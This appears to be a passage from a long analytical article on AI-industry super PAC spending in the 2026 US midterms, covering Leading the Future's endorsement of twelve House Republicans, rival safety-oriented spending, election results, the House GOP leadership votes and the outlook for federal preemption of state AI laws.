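By 1 December the committee had spent $7.88 million on ten Republicans, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. It supported eight of them:

| Candidate | Amount in support |
|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | $1.49 million |
| Celeste Maloy | $998,739 |
| Rhett Marques | $959,908 |
| Alex Mealer | $904,612 |
| Scott Singer | $857,426 |
| Kevin Hern | $808,341 |
| John Cowan | $758,576 |
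| Pete Ricketts | $262,625 |

None of the twelve appears in the committee's entries, which add up to its full total, so missing data doesn't explain their absence. The committee, which calls for safeguards, also spent about $838,000 against two Republicans, Daniel Franzese and Briscoe Cain. It was therefore more willing to oppose Republicans than Leading the Future's network, which has never attacked one.

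Only Maloy and Hern were sitting House members. Most of the others were trying to enter Congress, and some faced difficult general elections. According to News Radio KOTA's *Two House races take center stage* (2026), a Fox News story, the committee saw Marques' race in Alabama and Singer's in Florida as important to keeping the Republican majority. It expected both men to challenge big technology companies, strengthen online protections for children and help the United States stay ahead of China. Republican leaders would find it hard to object to those goals, and the China argument is nearly identical to Leading the Future's.

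The committee also seems to ask more questions before it chooses. Public First Action planned to send candidates a questionnaire on transparency, child protection, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between state and federal rules. Stewart told Deseret News that Maloy was interviewed about AI legislation before she was endorsed. She had also once been his chief legal counsel in Congress, so personal connections may have mattered here too. If Leading the Future published a comparable questionnaire with the twelve members' answers, it would remove most of the guesswork about its April list.

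Kevin Hern is the only member in either of Leading the Future's rounds whom the rival committee also supported. Public First's arm spent about 70 percent more on him than American Mission did, according to Transformer's figures. Support from two crypto super PACs brought total spending on him to $2.3 million.

Hern can't have promised both AI networks everything they wanted on state laws. He might have given each a general answer it liked, since both say they favour some national rules. But he was also the front-runner for a Senate seat, which gave both networks an obvious reason to want a good relationship with him. His case suggests that a member's supporters are an unreliable guide to his policy, and it is among the better evidence for the access explanation.

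### What the group says, and what its critics say

Leading the Future says its work serves the national interest. According to its mission statement, it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and politicians who support those policies. Moffatt said in May that the group wanted "a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress". Vlasto has described its supporters in both parties as people who put "the politics and extremes aside". On this account, the twelve are simply part of a coalition for a sensible federal law.

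Demand Progress, a progressive group that tracks the network's spending, says the coalition exists to prevent safeguards. Its AI adviser, Colin McGlynn, argued that politicians who take money from people who say "don't regulate anything" lose their credibility, according to Common Dreams. That overstates the position of Leading the Future, which accepted New York's AI safety law in its final, weaker form and says it supports rules to protect children and privacy. The critics have a stronger case when they point to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which opposes state regulation and has urged Congress to adopt the White House's recommendations. Those recommendations would take power from the states and impose few duties on developers.

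Campaign Legal Center objects to the donors' influence regardless of which laws they want. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that a few of them are drowning out everyone else. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their own area. The criticism covers Anthropic's money as well as Andreessen Horowitz's, so Leading the Future can fairly reply that its opponents use the same methods, but this doesn't answer the complaint that a handful of rich donors are paying for both sides of the argument.

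Phil Lyman, Maloy's primary opponent in Utah, made the same complaint from the right. In a statement to Deseret News, he attacked her for support from Public First's committee, which wants stronger safeguards. He compared the committee's help to a steak dinner and suggested she would know who was paying even without coordination. If voters react to AI money in general, the differences between the two networks won't protect the members they endorse.

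The Guardrails Alliance has tried to make Leading the Future's endorsements a liability. Its page lists $18.7 million in spending on endorsed candidates next to a count of eight politicians, all Democrats, although Leading the Future's network spent far less than that supporting Democrats in the whole election. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October the alliance announced $1.2 million in adverts against Flint, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez, all of whom Leading the Future had backed. None of the twelve House GOP Champions was a target. By then, pressure had also reached Leading the Future's donors, and Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from technology workers.

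## Checking what happened after April: elections, party leadership and federal law

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate, as Hallas reported in *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (2026). Leading the Future had endorsed twelve House Republicans in April, when their party held the majority. Those who return in January will be in the minority.

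### How the twelve did

The evidence is firm for Emmer and Joyce and indirect for four others:

| Member | Outcome | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Emmer | Won, 55.6% to 44.4% | Early count; a forecaster had rated the seat Solid Republican |
| John Joyce | Won | Race called on election night; rated Solid Republican |
| August Pfluger | Won | He ran for a party post in the next Congress a week later |
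| Guy Reschenthaler | Almost certainly won | The crypto network that backed him won every race in which its candidate was the favourite |
| Russell Fry | Seat probably stayed Republican | The party lost one of its six South Carolina seats, apparently the 1st; Fry's is the 7th |
| Moore | Depends which Moore | If he is Barry Moore, he won the Republican nomination for the Senate and is leaving the House |

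Certified counts from state election offices would show whether Gill, McCormick, Obernolte, Yakym, Jack and Haridopolos won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes none of the six among its losing candidates, but its list covers only competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. Seats that looked safe don't establish that all six won, either. *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo from The Bench, a group that recruits Democratic candidates, counted 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in seats Trump had carried by at least ten points. The group has a motive to advertise such upsets, and some of those leads may not have lasted, but even half that number would be a lot.

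Leading the Future released its list in April, after the Texas primaries in March, so its endorsement could not have helped Gill or Pfluger in those races. Emmer faced Michael Foley in his primary on 11 August, according to Ballotpedia's *Minnesota's 6th Congressional District election, 2026*. Akashic's *MN-06*, a page on a small forecasting site, called Foley a minor challenger.

### Why a win in a safe seat says so little

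If each of a dozen safe incumbents has a 97 percent chance of winning without help, all twelve will win about 69 percent of the time. If an endorsement raised each member's chance to 98 percent, which would be a large effect for a press release, all twelve would win about 78 percent of the time. A clean sweep would therefore be only about 1.13 times as likely if the endorsement worked as if it did nothing, so it would be weak evidence that the endorsement worked.

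Margins are more informative than wins if the district has not changed. Texas and California redrew their congressional maps in 2025, so the 2024 margins for Gill, Pfluger and Obernolte may reflect a different set of voters. Comparing their 2024 and 2026 margins would first require adding up the 2024 precinct votes within the new boundaries. Emmer's margins are easier to compare because his district's boundaries have been the same since January 2023.

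In 2024 Emmer received 260,095 votes and his Democratic opponent 155,836, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State. In 2026 he received 200,941 and Doug Chapin 160,446, according to VoteWiser's *House Majority Whip Rep. Emmer wins MN 6th Congressional District*, a repost of a local news story. Counting only the two main candidates:

- 2024 margin: (260,095 − 155,836) / 415,931 = 25.1 points
- 2026 margin: (200,941 − 160,446) / 361,387 = 11.2 points

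Emmer's margin fell by 13.9 points, but 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans generally, so we can't learn anything about the endorsement from that drop alone. Across Minnesota's House races, the Democratic lead grew from 0.9 points to 13.1, a shift of 12.2. Emmer's margin therefore fell about 1.7 points more than the statewide shift.

There is no good reason to conclude that Leading the Future cost him 1.7 points. Brad Finstad, a Republican in the state's 1st district who was on neither of the group's lists, lost by 317 votes after his margin shifted by 17.2 points. A recount confirmed the result on 3 December. Districts in the same state can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to AI money, such as the quality of the challenger. An endorsement without a large advertising campaign would probably move the margin by much less than that, which is too little to detect in one district.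 Comparing all twelve with similar Republicans whom the group did not endorse would be better, but still open to dispute, because the group did not choose the twelve at random.

Emmer's margin shrank because far more people voted for the Democrat than in 2022, the previous midterm, not because many of his supporters left him. Inside Elections' *Minnesota 6th District* gives Emmer 198,145 votes in 2022 and the Democrat 120,852. By the next midterm, Emmer's total had risen by about 2,800 votes and the Democratic total by about 39,600. Emmer still won comfortably because Trump had carried the district by almost 20 points in 2024.

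### The network's record in November

According to White, the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

The dollar figures mainly reflect crypto spending. More than $64 million of the losing money went into the Ohio Senate race, where crypto groups failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown. Without Ohio, spending on the losing side totals less than $11 million, well below the amount spent on winners. The count of races is harder to discount, but it also combines groups with different aims. For example, the AI money for the losing Republicans in Maine and Kansas came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group outside the Leading the Future network.

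Leading the Future's own big loss was in South Carolina, where two of its affiliates spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) notes that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) names anger over data centres as one of the causes of the Democratic victories.

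The national swing against her party caused some of Graham's defeat, but probably not all of it. Republican House candidates in South Carolina won 50.7 percent of the combined vote to the Democrats' 48.1 percent, so a Republican who matched them would have won. This comparison is rough because House totals also depend on how seriously each party contests every district. Data centres may explain the rest of her defeat, or it may have been something about Graham or Andrews unrelated to AI.

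Leading the Future's network spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary for North Carolina's 1st district, which she won. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 opposing her in the general election, and the Democrat Don Davis kept the seat. This was the network's second loss, or a win and a loss if the primary is counted separately. On 4 November, three other races with candidates the network had backed were still too close to call: Aaron Flint's in Montana, Jay Feely's in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez's in California.

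By 26 October the network had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Stan, citing *WIRED*, puts its final general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and its remaining cash at just over $20 million. Holding back may have been sensible in a bad year for Republicans, but it also kept the group's money out of many of the races where it could have affected who won.

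### How each side counts a win

Leading the Future has said little in its own defence and did not answer The Intercept's request for comment before the election. Its case rests mostly on the primaries, which Moffatt was already citing as successes in April. That case is respectable. Most of the year's decisive AI spending came in primaries. Alex Bores, the group's main target, lost his, and several of the newcomers American Mission supported won their nominations.

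Critics dispute that Bores's defeat was a win for Leading the Future. The winner of the primary, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not obviously give the industry a friendlier congressman. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), one critic pointed out that Leading the Future had not celebrated the result and took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. Bores thought the attacks had drawn attention to AI as an issue. But Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him, and he still lost.

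After November, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It has an obvious interest in that reading, and its own record was mixed. It helped defeat Gabe Evans in Colorado but also backed Rhett Marques, who lost in Alabama even though his district had been redrawn to favour his party. Stan reports that, in *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Since Republicans backed by the other side lost too, it is hard to blame the defeats on Leading the Future's position on regulation.

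Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, offers the best example of how much the method of counting matters. A spokesman said that it had supported winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, looked at the same network and sorted its races by how competitive they were:

| Method | Fairshake's result |
|---|---|
| All races, by its own count | 86 of 93 (92%) |
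| Races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 (100%) |
| Competitive races, including primaries | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Share of its $154.5 million spent on winners | About half |

White's two groups total 84 wins in 92 races. This differs slightly from Fairshake's own figure, but the difference is trivial compared with the gap between 92 and 56 percent. Either percentage can be calculated honestly. A network that wants to look formidable counts every race equally, so a safe incumbent's win after a cheap advert counts as much as a victory in a close Senate contest.

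Endorsements make this even easier because they need no adverts. A group that won five of its ten hard races would have a 50 percent success rate. If it also endorsed twelve incumbents who were certain to win, it could report 17 victories in 22 races, or 77 percent. Crypto groups have done something similar. In 2024, according to White, 32 of the 39 candidates endorsed by the advocacy group Stand With Crypto were incumbents, and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

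It isn't yet known whether Leading the Future will count the April list this way. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, already separates competitive races, which forecasters rate Toss-up or Lean, from those rated Likely or Solid. On election night, White recorded Joyce's race as "Goal achieved" but also tagged it "Backing the winners", the tracker's label for money that helped the favourite in a race rated Solid. That seems the fairest treatment, since American Mission wanted Joyce to win and he did, but he would almost certainly have won without its adverts.

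The strategy depends on legislators fearing the industry's money. A poor record in competitive races will reduce that fear if they conclude that the money can't decide a close race. The remaining $20 million or so still gives the network some influence, particularly in primaries, where fewer people vote and the network has done better.

### Emmer against Pfluger

House Republicans chose their leaders for the next Congress on 10 November. Speaker Mike Johnson had decided to step down after the losses (Green, 2026, *Tom Emmer wins No. 2 spot in House GOP minority*). Jim Jordan, the Judiciary Committee chairman, beat Steve Scalise in the race for party leader (MPR News, 2026, *Rep. Jim Jordan of Ohio elected to lead House Republicans*). Leading the Future had endorsed Scalise in its second round and left Jordan off both lists.

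Both candidates for whip were on the April list. Emmer beat Pfluger by 103 votes to 76 in a secret ballot, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tom Emmer Moves Up to House GOP’s No. 2 Job* (2026). Pfluger would have won if 14 of Emmer's voters had switched.

AI does not seem to have been an issue in the race for whip. In his letter to colleagues, Pfluger argued that the party had wasted opportunities and needed fresh ideas. Emmer stressed honesty in his letter and said that the minority's only goal was to become the majority again. These descriptions come from a personal newsletter post, *Pfluger Challenges Emmer for Whip and Calls for Fresh Ideas* (Mchunu, 2026), so the letters may have covered more than it mentions. After the vote, Emmer told reporters that it was "not a day for celebrating", according to the House Majority Whip's website.

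Leading the Future was certain to have an ally in the job whoever won, which is an advantage of endorsing incumbents widely and had no downside for the group in this case. The group had endorsed both candidates in one race and only the loser in the other, so it would be wrong to credit it with Emmer's victory or blame it for Scalise's defeat.

Emmer has moved up in rank but lost power. As majority whip, he ranked third, behind the Speaker and the majority leader. The minority has no Speaker, so he will rank second, as Jordan's deputy, according to CBS News' *Minnesota Rep. Tom Emmer to stay in GOP leadership*. But the majority decides which bills reach the floor and which amendments members may offer. Emmer can no longer help the leadership pass a bill with Republican votes alone, as he did with the 2025 budget bill.

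A minority whip still matters when the majority needs votes from the other party. The House often passes less contentious bills under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. Democratic leaders might also lose some of their own members' votes on an AI bill and look for Republican votes to replace them. In either case, Emmer would know how many Republicans might support the bill. His office has so far promised to confront the Democrats over what it calls their "far-left agenda", which doesn't suggest much interest in helping them pass bills.

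Other endorsed members will lose posts simply because their party lost. Brett Guthrie and French Hill, both endorsed in the second round, will no longer chair Energy and Commerce and Financial Services, respectively, and Pfluger will no longer chair his subcommittee on counterterrorism. Republicans will also have fewer seats on Energy and Commerce, where Fry, Joyce, Obernolte and Pfluger sit, because committee seats roughly follow each party's share of the House. Junior members usually lose their seats first. Emmer decides who serves as chief deputy whip, the job Reschenthaler holds, so Reschenthaler had more reason than most to want Emmer to win.

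Obernolte may have held a party leadership post in April in addition to his committee seats. *House Republican Conference*, an online reference page, names him as chairman of the House Republican Policy Committee in a list of party leaders dated 16 April 2026, the day of the announcement. The previous chairman, Kevin Hern, was by then running for the Senate. If the list is right, the first round included at least two of the party's elected leaders, Emmer and Obernolte, which makes it seem somewhat more likely that the group was seeking access.

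Gabe Evans, whom Leading the Future had not endorsed, lost his competitive seat to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. Evans was one of the two Republicans who had asked the administration to act against burdensome state AI laws, and the Public First network spent $600,000 opposing him. If Leading the Future had mainly wanted to protect the House's most committed supporters of preemption, it would have had far more reason to help Evans than anyone in a safe seat.

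### The national framework in Congress

After the announcement, Obernolte did most of the twelve's visible work on AI law, through an April package with Lieu, a June draft with a three-year preemption clause, and a July bill on advanced models. The June draft had still not become a bill.

By the election, none of this had produced the law that Leading the Future wanted. Two days later, Stan still described the network's aim as a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A bill has to get through committee, the House and the Senate, where the 60-vote threshold makes passage especially difficult. The crypto industry's Clarity Act, for example, passed the House in July 2025 with votes from both parties, but more than a year later Emmer was still urging the Senate to act on it.

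Republicans keep both chambers until the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Congress has traditionally used the weeks after an election to attach unrelated provisions to bills it feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defence bill, which supporters of preemption tried to use in late 2025. Those supporters have a strong reason to try again before Republicans lose control. But the Senate's 60-vote threshold applies to the defence bill too, and Democrats, soon to be in charge, have little reason to accept a weak deal in December when they could write their own version in the spring.

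Any bill that has not become law by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That includes Baumgartner's five-year ban on enforcing state AI rules and Obernolte's bills, as well as Pfluger's bill on terrorists' use of generative AI, unless the Senate passes it first. Republicans put the ten-year moratorium of 2025 in a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority. They will no longer have a majority in either chamber, so they will not be able to use that method.

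Democratic control probably rules out preempting state laws without replacing them, an approach Lieu said both parties disliked. Democrats could still offer to preempt some state laws in return for binding duties on developers. They would need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Of the twelve, Obernolte is best placed for such a negotiation if he kept his seat, because his partners Lieu and Trahan will be in the majority. Leading the Future's support for Democrats also looks more useful than it did in April, because their party will set the House's agenda. Two of the Democrats it endorsed, Josh Gottheimer and Ritchie Torres, won on election night, according to White.

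Trump's executive order does not depend on Congress. After January, the Justice Department's task force can keep suing states over their AI laws, and the administration can keep using federal money as leverage. Democratic committee chairmen will be able to hold hearings and demand documents, but they can't repeal the order without a law that Trump would have to sign.
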